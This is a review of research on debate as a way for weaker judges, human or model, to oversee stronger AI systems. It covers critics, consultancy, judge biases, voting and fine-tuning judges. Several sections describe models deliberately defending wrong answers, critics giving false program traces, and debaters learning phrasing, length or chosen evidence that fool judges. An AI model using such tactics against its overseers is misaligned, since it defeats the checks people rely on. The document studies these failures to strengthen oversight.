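Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. Chance could explain the differences for the other two, gpt-oss and the small Qwen judge, whose samples were large enough to detect gains of about 3 and 5 points, respectively. The larger Qwen judge's gain depends partly on its instructions, and falls to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

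Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more bad solutions. The published error counts imply that the larger Qwen judge accepted about 61% of wrong programs after a consultancy and 33% after a debate. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of wrong puzzle solutions accepted fell from about 49% to 22%, and for Opus 4.5 from 70% to 47%. A model trained on the debate verdicts would still be rewarded for between a fifth and a half of its wrong answers.

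A critique can also correct a judge that is too suspicious, as Opus 4.5 was when it saw only a solution. The critic's first message raised Opus 4.5's acceptance of right answers by 33 points and of wrong answers by 9.

### Why one critique was enough

The critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's verdict after that message alone matched its verdict after the full debate on 94% to 99% of problems. The speeches did lead the smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, to accept 104 solutions it had rejected and reject 28 it had accepted, but it became no better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

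Stopping after one critique also saves money. By the team's estimates, a full debate between Opus models cost $1.55 per puzzle and a single critique cost $0.76, when the proposer's answer was already available. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, the costs were about $0.06 and $0.02. Adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic made no clear difference to the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

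Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge tests the critic's claims. In both pairings where debate brought no gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Because the two conditions failed together, we can't tell from these results whether either failure alone would have prevented a gain. There were also only five pairings, and the two without gains both involved code.

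A further test supports the condition about the critic's ability. The team kept the larger Qwen transcripts and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written them. The judge's score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 with consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 with debate, so the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to 3. A better judge could find most of the errors without help. The team recommends testing the critic and the unaided judge on a small set of problems with known answers before using debate.

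### Checking a critique and taking it on trust

In one programming problem, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or to report that no such tree exists. The proposed program treated any total below n as impossible, but the minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge worked through the sample inputs, drew up a table of ticks and accepted the program. With a critic who pointed out the minimum, the judge derived it again and made a new test with three nodes and a total of 3. The program's lower bound allowed this total, but the smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, so the program was wrong.

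By contrast, the gpt-oss-20B judge wrongly dismissed a similar objection. The critic said that a program failed on input 0, where the correct output is 1. The judge replied that the program had a special case for 0 and accepted it with 99% confidence. The program had no such case and would have printed 4. The critic also made a mistake, claiming the output would be 0.

On the puzzles, judges who accepted wrong solutions had usually adopted the proposer's rule and tested only whether the solution followed it. Opus 4.5 accepted one grid with 165 wrong cells after confirming the rows that the consultant had already gone through. The rule failed on one of the puzzle's examples, but the judge hadn't tested it there.

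A language model, Claude Opus, decided which judges had checked, and no person has confirmed a sample of its decisions. The fall for gpt-oss is too large to be explained by errors in those decisions, but a 10-point gap between two judges in the table may not reflect a real difference.

### Running code and searching for sources

Judges in these experiments had to trace each program without running it. If the gpt-oss judge had been able to run the program, it would have seen immediately that the output was 4. It would still have had to work out that the correct output was 1, because running a program doesn't show what it should output.

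Even that would have ended many of the arguments. In another transcript, a critic simulated a correct program, forgot to update a counter and claimed that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace. Critics wrongly rejected correct solutions in 3% to 11% of code debates but in less than 2% of puzzle debates. Elasky and colleagues suspect that a judge who can't run a program easily believes a false trace of it, while a false rule for a puzzle visibly fails on the examples.

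Judges invent errors too. A Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled a proposer and a critic who had both correctly approved a program. It described a bug that the line before it prevents, then gave two contradictory traces of the same example. The judge was instructed to verify the program independently, and with a tool to run the program, it could have done so without having to imagine the result.

A failed test proves a program wrong only if the test is correct. Before the main study, the team ran debates on a different programming benchmark, BigCodeBench. Judges accepted 90% of supposedly wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw the solution alone. The team traced the problem to the benchmark. A review by language models flagged 646 of its 1,140 tasks for unclear instructions, faulty tests or similar defects. In one task, the test file used an undefined constant, so every solution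 failed. A judge who saw those test results would have confidently rejected correct programs.

A program that passes its tests may still break on an input nobody tried, so passing proves less than failing. The critic can help by choosing the input it considers most damaging. The judge learns more from running that input than from rerunning the samples in the problem statement, which the proposer has probably already handled.

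A search engine also can confirm that a source exists and contains a given passage, but not that the source is right. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, search results helped the raters without a bonus, but those raters worked without debaters, so the result doesn't show how much search would add when an opponent is already looking for contrary evidence.

### How reliable a check has to be

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate how much a judge can conclude from a series of passed checks. Their setting is closer to consultancy than to debate: one language model defends a claim, and a person with limited time asks for details and checks them. The model may mislead the person in any way it likes. The calculation uses two numbers:

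- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person performs correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly.

To be sure of catching a false claim, the person has to do the check properly, which has probability c, and the check has to expose the error, which has probability 1 − q. In the worst case, every bungled check passes. A false claim therefore gets through one check with a probability of at most

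1 − c(1 − q).

One example in the analysis is a claim that two large matrices (tables of numbers), multiplied together, give a third. To check it without multiplying them out, the person can draw a random list of zeros and ones and multiply both sides of the equation by it, which takes far less arithmetic. If the claimed product is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, whatever the model outputs, so q is 0.5.

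If the person does this correctly 90% of the time, a false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/0.55, or about 1.82, after each pass. If any check fails, the person rejects the claim. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%, the person accepts only when the score reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Five passes bring the score to 19.9, so the person needs a sixth.

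A true claim has to survive all six checks as well, and each is a chance for the person to blunder. If the model always supplies what the person asks for, the guaranteed probability of survival is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The same calculation for more careful judges gives:

| Checks performed correctly | False claim passes one check, at most | Passes needed | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
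| 90% | 55% | 6 | 53% |
| 95% | 52.5% | 5 | 77% |
| 99% | 50.5% | 5 | 95% |

When the judge is more careful, the number of checks barely changes, but it makes a large difference for true claims. Tools that do the arithmetic or put two records side by side are therefore useful mainly because they prevent false alarms. The figures in the last column fall further if the model sometimes fails to give a usable answer.

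Some checks are too weak to be practical. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference timetable with 100 requirements, such as a speaker not being in two rooms at once. If the timetable has one conflict, checking a random requirement finds it only 1% of the time. If the person performs checks correctly 90% of the time, they would need 332 passes in a row, and a true claim would almost never pass that many. Going through all 100 requirements once would be far better.

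By this standard, the "verified" label on a quotation is not evidence for an answer. A debater with the wrong answer can nearly always find a genuine sentence to quote, so q is 1 and the formula gives 1 however well the software works. The label protects the judge from invented evidence, but any reason to believe the answer has to come from what the quotation says and from the opponent's failure to produce a better one.

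An opponent can do much better than a random draw. A critic who has found the one conflict in the timetable will point to it, and the judge can confirm it with a single comparison. But the judge loses the guarantee that random checks provide, because the critic may miss the conflict. The acceptance rates in the code and puzzle experiments are averages for particular models, and a proposer trained to deceive might do better against the same judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing random checks with questions that follow the conversation, but their formula counts only the random ones. If one check in five on the timetable is random, the number of passes needed rises from 332 to 1,663.

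The values of c in these calculations are assumptions, and the team did not test people. A person's average success rate would not be enough, because the guarantee has to hold even when the model makes its answers as hard to check as it can.

The team also tested a model as the judge, letting it choose its own questions with no prescribed checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. In runs where Sonnet never changed its answer, Haiku accepted 67% of its correct answers and 15% of its wrong ones. When the team told Sonnet to deliberately defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted 6% of the answers, or 9% when the team also told Sonnet that its judge was a smaller model.

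The same pair then took 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written to test the limits of expert knowledge. Haiku accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues think it may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims, and so questioned only the parts it partly understood. When GPT-5.5 answered the same questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged, Gemini accepted 73% of the correct first answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

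## Tests of prompts, examples, answer order and voting

Most tests of this kind use language models as judges, because a model can judge the same debate many times. The experimenter saves the transcript, changes one thing about the judge, and runs the judge on it again. A person who judged the same transcript twice would be influenced by the first reading, so with human judges the second verdict has to come from someone else, who may be a better or worse judge.

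Reusing transcripts also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a model judges the same 400 debates under two prompts, and the second prompt corrects 20 wrong verdicts but makes 8 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points, because only the 28 changed verdicts add noise. With a separate set of 400 debates for each prompt, the margin would be about 6 points, too large to distinguish a 3-point gain from chance.

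Khan and colleagues found that several such changes helped, at least for strong judges. Kenton and colleagues found that very little did. Khan's team used only the QuALITY stories, whereas Kenton's used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each and two possible answers per question:

- Three tasks hid a text from the judge. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in which the debaters could read an expert's explanation.
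- Five tasks hid nothing. They covered college subjects (MMLU), school mathematics with solutions in code (GSM8K), artificial logic puzzles (PrOntoQA), questions that invite popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and GPQA without the explanation.
- One task, MMMU, combined text with images.

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. All these models date from 2024 or earlier.

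| Change to the judge | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge both answer orders | Recommended, to cancel a preference for one position | No significant change in accuracy |
| Reason in writing first | Part of the voting test | No significant effect, or some harm |
| Add solved examples | About +6 points for GPT-4-Turbo with two to four; no help for GPT-3.5-Turbo | No significant gain with up to six |
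| Take a majority of three votes | +4 points in debate; up to −0.5 in consultancy | – |

### Which answer comes first

A judge has a position bias if it tends to choose the answer in a particular position, first or second, regardless of the arguments. Khan's team found this bias in all its model judges, most strongly in GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when swapping the answers changed its verdict, but it sometimes gave opposite verdicts with over 98% confidence in each. The team therefore ran each judge twice on every debate, once with the answers in each order.

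Kenton's team also saw position bias, more in debate than in the other protocols, but judging with the answers in both orders did not change average accuracy. A footnote in their study explains most of the disagreement with Khan's team, which always put the correct answer first when it used a single order, while Kenton's team chose the order at random.

Suppose a judge would be right 75% of the time without any bias, and its preference for the first answer adds 8 points when the correct answer comes first and subtracts 8 when it comes second. If the correct answer always comes first, the experimenter measures 83%, and judging both orders gives 75%. If the order is random, the average is already 75%, and judging both orders only reduces the noise. Both teams can therefore be right. Kenton's test was also less controlled, because the team generated new debates for the reversed order instead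 of reusing the old ones.

Randomizing the answer order is enough for an experimenter who only wants an average, but the judge still gets some individual questions wrong because of the order. Those errors matter when each verdict is used by itself, for example to decide the reward in training. Running both orders at least shows which verdicts change with the order and are therefore suspect.

Experimenters who show a judge both answer orders must also decide how to score a verdict that reverses. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of remedies for biased model judges, tested swapping the order on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial comparisons are meant to mislead judges. Swapping lowered accuracy by 11.1 points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini Pro and 6.5 for Llama. A rule that counts reversed verdicts as wrong could produce such a loss. For example, a judge that is right 80% of the time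 in each order but reverses itself on 15% of questions is right in both orders only 72.5% of the time.

Some newer models that reason before answering still show position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on pairs of chatbot answers, showing each pair in both orders. A judge that picks the same answer in both orders picks each position half the time. Each percentage point above 50% therefore requires another 2% of pairs in which the judge chose the same position both times, and so changed its answer. The last column below applies this arithmetic to their results, ignoring ties.

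| Judge | Verdicts for the favoured position | Pairs in which the answer changed with the order, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.8% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.4% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 69.2% | 38% |

Norman and colleagues predicted before the test that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all stay below 55% because they reason at length, but only Gemini did. More capable models are not necessarily less biased either, since GPT-5.4 was more biased than the older GPT-4o (54.5%). In *Flex-Judge* (2025), small judges trained to reason also leaned towards the first answer.

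None of these judges read a debate, and Kenton found that debate makes the bias worse, so the table may understate the problem. Rahman and colleagues did use debates, and found that the small Qwen-2.5-7B was less sensitive to speaking order than GPT-4o. Khan's results with weak and strong judges would suggest the opposite, so experimenters have to measure the bias for each new judge.

Khan's human judges showed little position bias in debates, though they showed more when they had no arguments to read. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding on debates. In its experiment, 369 people each judged one model-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. The debaters took turns, with three speeches each. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first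 and 41% when it spoke second.

That gap may come from differences between the stories rather than from speaking order. The experiment used only four mystery stories, and the truthful side spoke first in every debate about two of them and second in every debate about the other two. If the first two stories were easier, the result would look the same. The published p-value, below 0.001, treats the participants as independent and doesn't account for there being only two stories in each order. Running each story in both orders would separate the effect of order from that of the stories.

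### Word limits and padding

Khan's team noticed the preference for longer arguments when it tried to improve its debaters. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its arguments raised its win rate, but the new arguments were also longer, so the team couldn't tell whether they were better. It then asked every debater for 100 words and rejected any argument over 150. It needed the upper limit because models don't count words reliably. Claude 2.1, for example, sometimes exceeded its target by 70 words.

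A word limit protects the comparison between debaters from a judge's bias toward longer answers, but measuring that bias requires changing the length while holding the content fixed. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a model expands an answer with on-topic but redundant sentences and is told not to add information. If a judge then prefers the longer version, the padding must be the cause.

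In *Judging the Judges*, two Gemini models and Llama preferred padded answers, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o had almost no preference (−0.04). When the shorter answer was missing its end, all five models correctly chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. The Gemini and Llama judges rewarded length whether or not the extra text added content, while Claude and GPT-4o mostly rewarded completeness.

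Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict never exceeded 0.011. But they measured this on ordinary answers, where the longer one may also be clearer, vaguer or more often wrong, and these differences can hide a preference for length. The result is good evidence that current judges don't simply pick the longer answer, but weaker evidence that padding an answer wouldn't sway them.

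In the 2026 training study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, critics with no word limit learned to win by writing more, so a limit still seems worth having.

There is little evidence on people. In some of their debates, Liu and colleagues had one side argue at greater length, which shifted verdicts towards that side by 11.1 points (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 22.3). The longer side also received an additional supporting reason, which may account for some of any real effect. When the team pooled this with three other tricks (jargon, fallacies and framing the case early), it found a clearer shift of 8.6 points (2.9 to 14.2). However, it had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one of six model judges towards the side using it and turned none against that side, so the average attempt might have a smaller effect.

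### Reasoning before the verdict

Kenton's team found that asking judges to write out their reasoning before answering made no significant difference to accuracy or lowered it. The comparison was with the team's usual prompt, which asked for the answer alone. The team suspects that weak judges, once they begin reasoning for themselves, disregard better reasoning by the debaters.

*Judging the Judges* found the opposite on LLMBar, where chain of thought was the best single remedy for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama, which reached 87%, 76% and 71%. The two results are consistent if Kenton's explanation is right, because a judge comparing two ordinary answers has no debaters to ignore and only its own reasoning to use. A simple test would be to check whether written reasoning does the most harm where the debaters are far stronger than the judge, and none where the judge answers without a debate.

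Elasky and colleagues came across a similar problem in 2026. Their standard prompt contained four instructions that were supposed to make the judge careful:

- work through an example before giving a verdict;
- treat the proposer's defence of its own solution as biased;
- call a solution wrong only with a specific input on which it fails;
- lean towards "correct" when in doubt.

But the judge sometimes overruled both debaters with an invented counterexample, often containing an arithmetic mistake. The team deleted all four instructions and had the judges reread the same programming transcripts. The table shows how well the judges separated right solutions from wrong ones, measured by macro-F1 on a 100-point scale.

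| Judge | Protocol | Four instructions | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Debate | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Consultancy | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Debate | 83.7 | 83.9 |

Only the smaller judge in consultancy changed by more than chance would explain. The instructions had led it to reject correct programs, and with no critic in the transcript it had little else to base its verdict on. The team removed all four instructions at once, so the data can't show which one caused this. The requirement to work through an example is a plausible cause, because it gives a judge that makes arithmetic mistakes more chances to make them.

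A badly worded prompt can thus increase debate's advantage over consultancy without changing debate. An experimenter may do this by accident by tuning the judge's prompt on debates and then reusing it for consultancy.

### Solved examples

A judge model may have seen very few debates in training, so including finished debates in the prompt, each followed by the correct answer, could show it the task. Khan's team took its examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. It kept debates with three rounds and fewer than 1,600 tokens, removed the human judge's messages, and balanced the examples so that A and B were correct equally often. Otherwise, the judge could learn from the examples to prefer one letter.

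Two to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points. Adding more did not raise it further and sometimes lowered it. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse as the number of examples grew, perhaps because it had trouble with long prompts in general. Debates that had fooled human judges, which the team guessed would be more instructive, worked as well as random examples when up to four were used, and worse when more were used.

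Kenton's team increased the number of examples from zero to six and balanced the order of the answers, but saw no significant improvement. Two things other than a real conflict could explain this result.

Most of its four judges were models that Khan's results suggest would not be helped. One was GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro was about as good a judge as GPT-3.5, and Gemma 7B was worse. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro was a clear candidate for a gain, so the two studies disagree only about strong judges, with one such model in each.

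The test may also have been too small to detect a gain as large as Khan's. Kenton's three tasks with hidden texts, the ones most like Khan's, had 384 questions in total. If a judge is right about 75% of the time and its verdicts with and without examples are independent, the margin of error on the difference is 6 points for the three tasks together and nearly 11 for a single task. The margin would be narrower if the judge saw the same transcripts with and without examples.

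The results on the nine tasks make it unlikely that examples help by 6 points everywhere. Examples may help most where the judge has to learn something unusual, such as how much weight to give verified quotations, and less where it can work on the problem itself. Neither study varied the task and the judge's strength together with enough questions to check this.

### Three votes from one model

A language model's output is partly random, so a judge may give different verdicts on the same transcript, and the experimenter can take the majority of several. Khan's team did this with GPT-4-Turbo on 400 questions, asking for written reasoning and setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0.8. Taking the majority of three votes raised debate accuracy by 4 points and removed 19% of the errors, which implies a rise from about 79% to 83%. Using more than three votes did not improve accuracy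 further.

The size of the gain shows what kind of mistakes the judge was making. If each vote is right with probability p and the votes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If each vote were independent and had a 79% chance of being correct, a majority of three would be correct 89% of the time and a majority of five 93%. The judge's accuracy stopped improving at 83%, so its votes were not independent.

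Suppose instead that the transcript misleads the judge on some questions, so that every vote is wrong, and that the judge makes only occasional random errors on the rest. Matching both 79% for one vote and 83% for three requires the judge to be misled on about 16% of questions and each vote to have about a 6% chance of error on the others. Three votes then remove most of the random errors, and even an unlimited number would reach only 84%. This simple model fits the finding that extra votes didn't help, though other models might fit it too.

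Many of a judge's mistakes persist when it repeats the judgment. Kenton's team read 12 TruthfulQA debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged and found that in six of them the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had exploited the ambiguity. A judge that accepts the misleading reading once will probably accept it again. Position bias also persists. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, the two most biased judges in the table above, gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparison. If an experimenter is collecting several votes anyway, dividing them between the two answer orders is better than repeating one order.

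In consultancy, the same voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. That is too small to be sure of, but a loss makes sense for a judge that believes most consultants, because voting makes the more likely verdict on a question even more likely, including when it is wrong. Suppose the judge believes 90% of honest consultants and 75% of dishonest ones, for an accuracy of 57.5%. With a majority vote of three, it would believe 97% of the honest ones and 84% of the dishonest ones, and its accuracy would fall to 56.4%. In Khan's test, voting increased the debate advantage by a little over 4 points, nearly all of it from higher accuracy in debate.

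### Pooling verdicts from several people

Different people should share fewer mistakes than copies of one model. In Khan's main test, four to eight people judged each of the 47 questions in each format, so the team could later calculate how groups of different sizes would have done. It tried four rules for choosing a group's answer: follow the most confident judge, take a simple majority, add up the judges' confidence in each answer, or square the confidences before adding them.

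The rules can disagree when, for example, three judges are 55% sure of A and two are 95% sure of B. A simple majority chooses A, whereas adding the confidences chooses B. Adding confidences helps only if more confident judges are right more often, and overconfidence can undermine this. Here, the two rules that added confidences did best in every format. They raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and six judges gave the best result. Consultancy also improved but remained less accurate than debate.

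If human judges were right 88% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 96% of the time with three judges and 98.6% with five. The pooled results come close to these figures, unlike the model's three votes. People apparently overlooked different things, or the debates they read had different weaknesses. An experimenter could find out which by comparing groups whose members all read the same transcript with groups whose members each read a separate debate on the same question.

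The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, since the difference between 95% and 98% is only one or two of the 47 questions. Six judges also cost six times as much in wages as one. Still, no other change to the human judge in Khan's study had a measured effect of 7 to 10 points.

Pooling judges' votes lowers accuracy on subjects where most people start out wrong, as does selecting judges by their agreement with the group. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right, about the rate in Carro and colleagues' debate group before the debate, a majority of three has a 35% chance.

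## Training experiments: fine-tuning model judges on debates

Unlike prompts, examples and votes, fine-tuning changes the judge model itself. The experimenter trains the model on hundreds of finished debates, adjusting its weights to make the desired verdict more likely. The aim may be a more accurate judge, or one whose probabilities are good enough to serve as a reward for the debaters.

A training example contains the question, the two answers, the transcript and a target, which is the text the model should produce after reading the rest. In the debate about Pashkov, the spy who sold small arms to some Cubans, an experimenter could choose any of these targets:

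| Target | Text to produce | What it teaches | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label | "A" | To predict the correct answer from anything in the example that helps | The model memorises answers, or relies on habits of the old debaters |
| Human verdict and confidence | "A, 99%" | To predict what a person would decide | The model copies people's mistakes |
| Human reasoning | The judge's written reasoning, then the answer | To write as a human judge writes | The model picks up the wording without judging any better |

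The gold label and the human verdict agree here only because the judge asked for more rounds. If an example were cut off after the opening statements, its target would be "A" under the gold label and "B, 70%" under the human verdict.

Fine-tuning penalizes the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the target. For a one-letter target, this is the same logarithmic scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used for their human judges. A model trained on gold labels therefore does best by assigning 70% to A when A is correct in 70% of the debates that look alike to it. If the targets are human verdicts, the best probability for A is the share of those debates in which people chose A, whether or not they were right.

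If the training target includes written reasoning as well as a verdict, most of the loss comes from predicting the wording of the reasoning. With 99 tokens of reasoning and a one-token verdict, only one of the 100 predictions the model is trained on is the verdict.

### Correct answers helped and human reasoning hurt

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples from the debates between people that Michael and colleagues had collected. They put each transcript into their usual judge prompt and added either the letter of the correct answer or the human judge's reasoning.

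Fine-tuning on gold labels made GPT-3.5-Turbo as accurate as Claude 2.1, which was not fine-tuned, but fine-tuning on human reasoning made it less accurate. GPT-3.5-Turbo had not improved when given solved examples in its prompt, so it evidently could learn from past debates through fine-tuning but not by reading them all at once before a new one.

The team attributes the bad result to two things: deliberation is difficult for language models, and learning to imitate people's reasoning stops them from learning to deliberate efficiently. The team did not test this explanation. The penalty on wording described above is another possible cause, as are mistakes in the human reasoning, since judges in the original study got 16% of these debates wrong. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having the model write its own reasoning and then training it only on the attempts that reached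 the correct answer. If accuracy rose, the problem would be the human reasoning rather than written reasoning in general.

The training set was also less varied than 569 independent samples would be. Michael and colleagues analysed 154 debates between people, so many samples probably came from different stages of the same debate. GPT-3.5-Turbo was already a weak judge in early 2024, and a current model trained to reason at length might respond differently to either target.

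### A judge trained on human verdicts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, needed a judge they could use to train debaters. GPT-4-Turbo was accurate enough, but it gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were right.

A judge that believes 72 of 100 consultants when only 50 are right must believe at least 22 who are wrong, so its accuracy in consultancy can't exceed 78%. Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge in Khan's study agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time, which by the same reasoning limits its accuracy to 60%. Compared with accuracy that low, debate would look good almost regardless of its merits.

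The team fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the studies by Michael and by Khan, training it to predict the human judges' verdicts and their confidence, from 50% to 100%. The team estimates that about 10% of the verdicts were wrong. This seems low, because the error rates in Khan's main test would make about 17% wrong for this mix of debates and consultancies, and the error rates in Michael's study were mostly higher still. Either the chosen transcripts were easier than average or the verdicts contain more errors than the team thought.

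In the consultancy examples taken from Khan's study, the team also paired the consultant's first speech with the verdict that the human judge gave after the third. They used only the first speech so that they could cover more questions, but the model judge thus learned to predict the opinion of someone who had read more than it had. The team defends this partly by saying that Khan and colleagues found accuracy no higher after three rounds than after one. That is true of Khan's debates, but in consultancy Khan's model judges became more accurate over the rounds. The mismatch may therefore have taught the judge to be more suspicious than the first speech alone justified.

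On held-out transcripts, fine-tuning made the judge more accurate and better calibrated in both debate and consultancy. The team had trained the model to write its confidence as a number, but the probabilities it assigned to each debater's name gave the best-calibrated results. Before fine-tuning, those probabilities had clustered near 0% and 100%.

The team then tested the judge with new debaters on 433 questions, leaving out any whose story had appeared in the training transcripts. The judge was right in 77% of debates and 68% of plain consultancies. To separate easy questions from hard ones, the team asked the debater model which answer it would rather defend. It chose the correct answer on 66% of the questions, and the team counted those as easy.

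| Questions | Debate | Consultancy | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 82.5% | 73.5% | 9 points |
| Hard | 65.7% | 56.7% | 9 points |

The advantage is the same in both rows, so it does not come only from questions that the debaters found easy.

### How the judge's confidence trained the debaters

Arnesen and colleagues used the judge's confidence to train a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, to debate. In each practice debate, one side wrote two opening speeches and two possible replies to follow each, giving four complete debates for the judge to score. Each reply's score was the judge's confidence in that side at the end of the debate, and each opening speech's score was the average of its two replies' scores.

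This gave three pairs of speeches to compare for each side of a question, one pair of openings and two pairs of replies. With 1,252 questions and two sides, each iteration added 7,512 pairs. The team then trained the debater to prefer the better speech in each pair, using a modified form of Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a model directly on comparisons between outputs. If the judge's confidence was C₀ after one speech and C₁ after the other, the training aimed for the debater to prefer the first with probability

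1 ÷ (1 + e^(−7(C₀ − C₁))).

If one speech leads to 80% confidence and the other to 60%, the target preference for the first speech is 80%. If the confidences are 65% and 60%, the target is only 59%, and the debater learns little from the pair. Calibration mattered because a judge whose confidence is always near 0% or 100% would score most pairs as ties and the rest as overwhelming victories, so the debater would get no credit for a modest improvement.

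Two versions of the method that used transformed confidence won 71% and 67% of their debates against a model that had learned only which speech the judge preferred. Using the untransformed confidence worked slightly better than either.

After training, the debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and its speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words. Judge accuracy on debates rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶), even though the experiment used the same judge throughout and did not reward debaters for helping it find the truth. Training consultants against the same judge made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

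### Why a judge trained on old debaters may fail against new ones

A judge learns whatever distinguished right answers from wrong ones in its training debates. Suppose the honest debater quoted more words than its opponent in 75% of them. A judge could reach 75% accuracy just by counting quoted words. New debaters rewarded for winning would soon learn to quote as much as the rules allow, whichever side they argued. Counting would then be no better than chance, but the judge would be as confident as before.

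Arnesen's debaters learned to quote much more, and the judge's accuracy rose, so their quotations presumably contained real evidence. But the judge misjudged the new consultants at first. Its training data came from people and GPT-4-Turbo, and it sided with the weaker Llama consultants only 36% of the time before they had trained against it. Since half of them were right, it must have rejected at least 14 honest consultants in every 100 sessions. The team suspects that the consultants were either less skilled or unfamiliar to the judge.

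One remedy is to keep training the judge while the debaters learn. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did this with versions of Claude 2. The debater wrote one argument for each answer to a question about a QuALITY text, without seeing the opposing argument. Each argument received a reward or penalty based on how strongly the judge favoured its answer. On some questions, the judge also took a training step towards the gold label, so it kept learning from the debater's latest arguments.

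Radhakrishnan also trained a blind judge on the same questions and labels but without the arguments. The table shows accuracy on 500 questions kept out of training.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

These figures average over debaters of many skill levels, so the 4.6-point rise should reflect a better judge rather than better arguments. With 500 questions, the margin of error is at most about 5 points, and the update reports no significance test.

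In early runs without judge training, the debater often opened its case for a wrong answer by conceding that the right one might look correct at first glance, a phrase the judge tended to favor. Training the judge in parallel solved the problem, probably because a judge trained on gold labels soon learns to vote against a phrase that appears mainly in arguments for wrong answers, and the debater then has to drop it.

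### Judges trained on chosen evidence

A 2026 experiment, based on a demonstration in the original 2018 debate proposal, tested the same remedy with images instead of arguments, which made it possible to search directly for the agents' best moves. The judge, a small neural network, classified an image, such as a handwritten digit, after seeing only 4 of its 36 cells. In consultancy, an agent that could see the whole image named a class and revealed the four cells that best supported it. In debate, one agent named a class, then took turns with an opponent revealing cells. The opponent chose cells that would lower the judge's confidence in that class or, under some scoring rules, raise its confidence in a rival one.

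The agents could try out possible selections on the judge and use the ones that scored best, regardless of the truth. To keep the comparison fair, the experimenters allowed 1,296 trials per image under each protocol. In a four-turn debate, for example, the agents considered six cells on each turn, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 trials.

The experimenters first trained a judge on randomly chosen cells and then kept it fixed. On six sets of images, the judge named the true class less often as the consultant searched harder for persuasive cells. Accuracy fell by 3 to 23 points, depending on the set, because the consultant found unusual combinations of cells that fooled the judge. It fell much less in debate, where the opponent could spoil those combinations by revealing other cells. When the agents searched as hard as they could, the judge was 5 to 23 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

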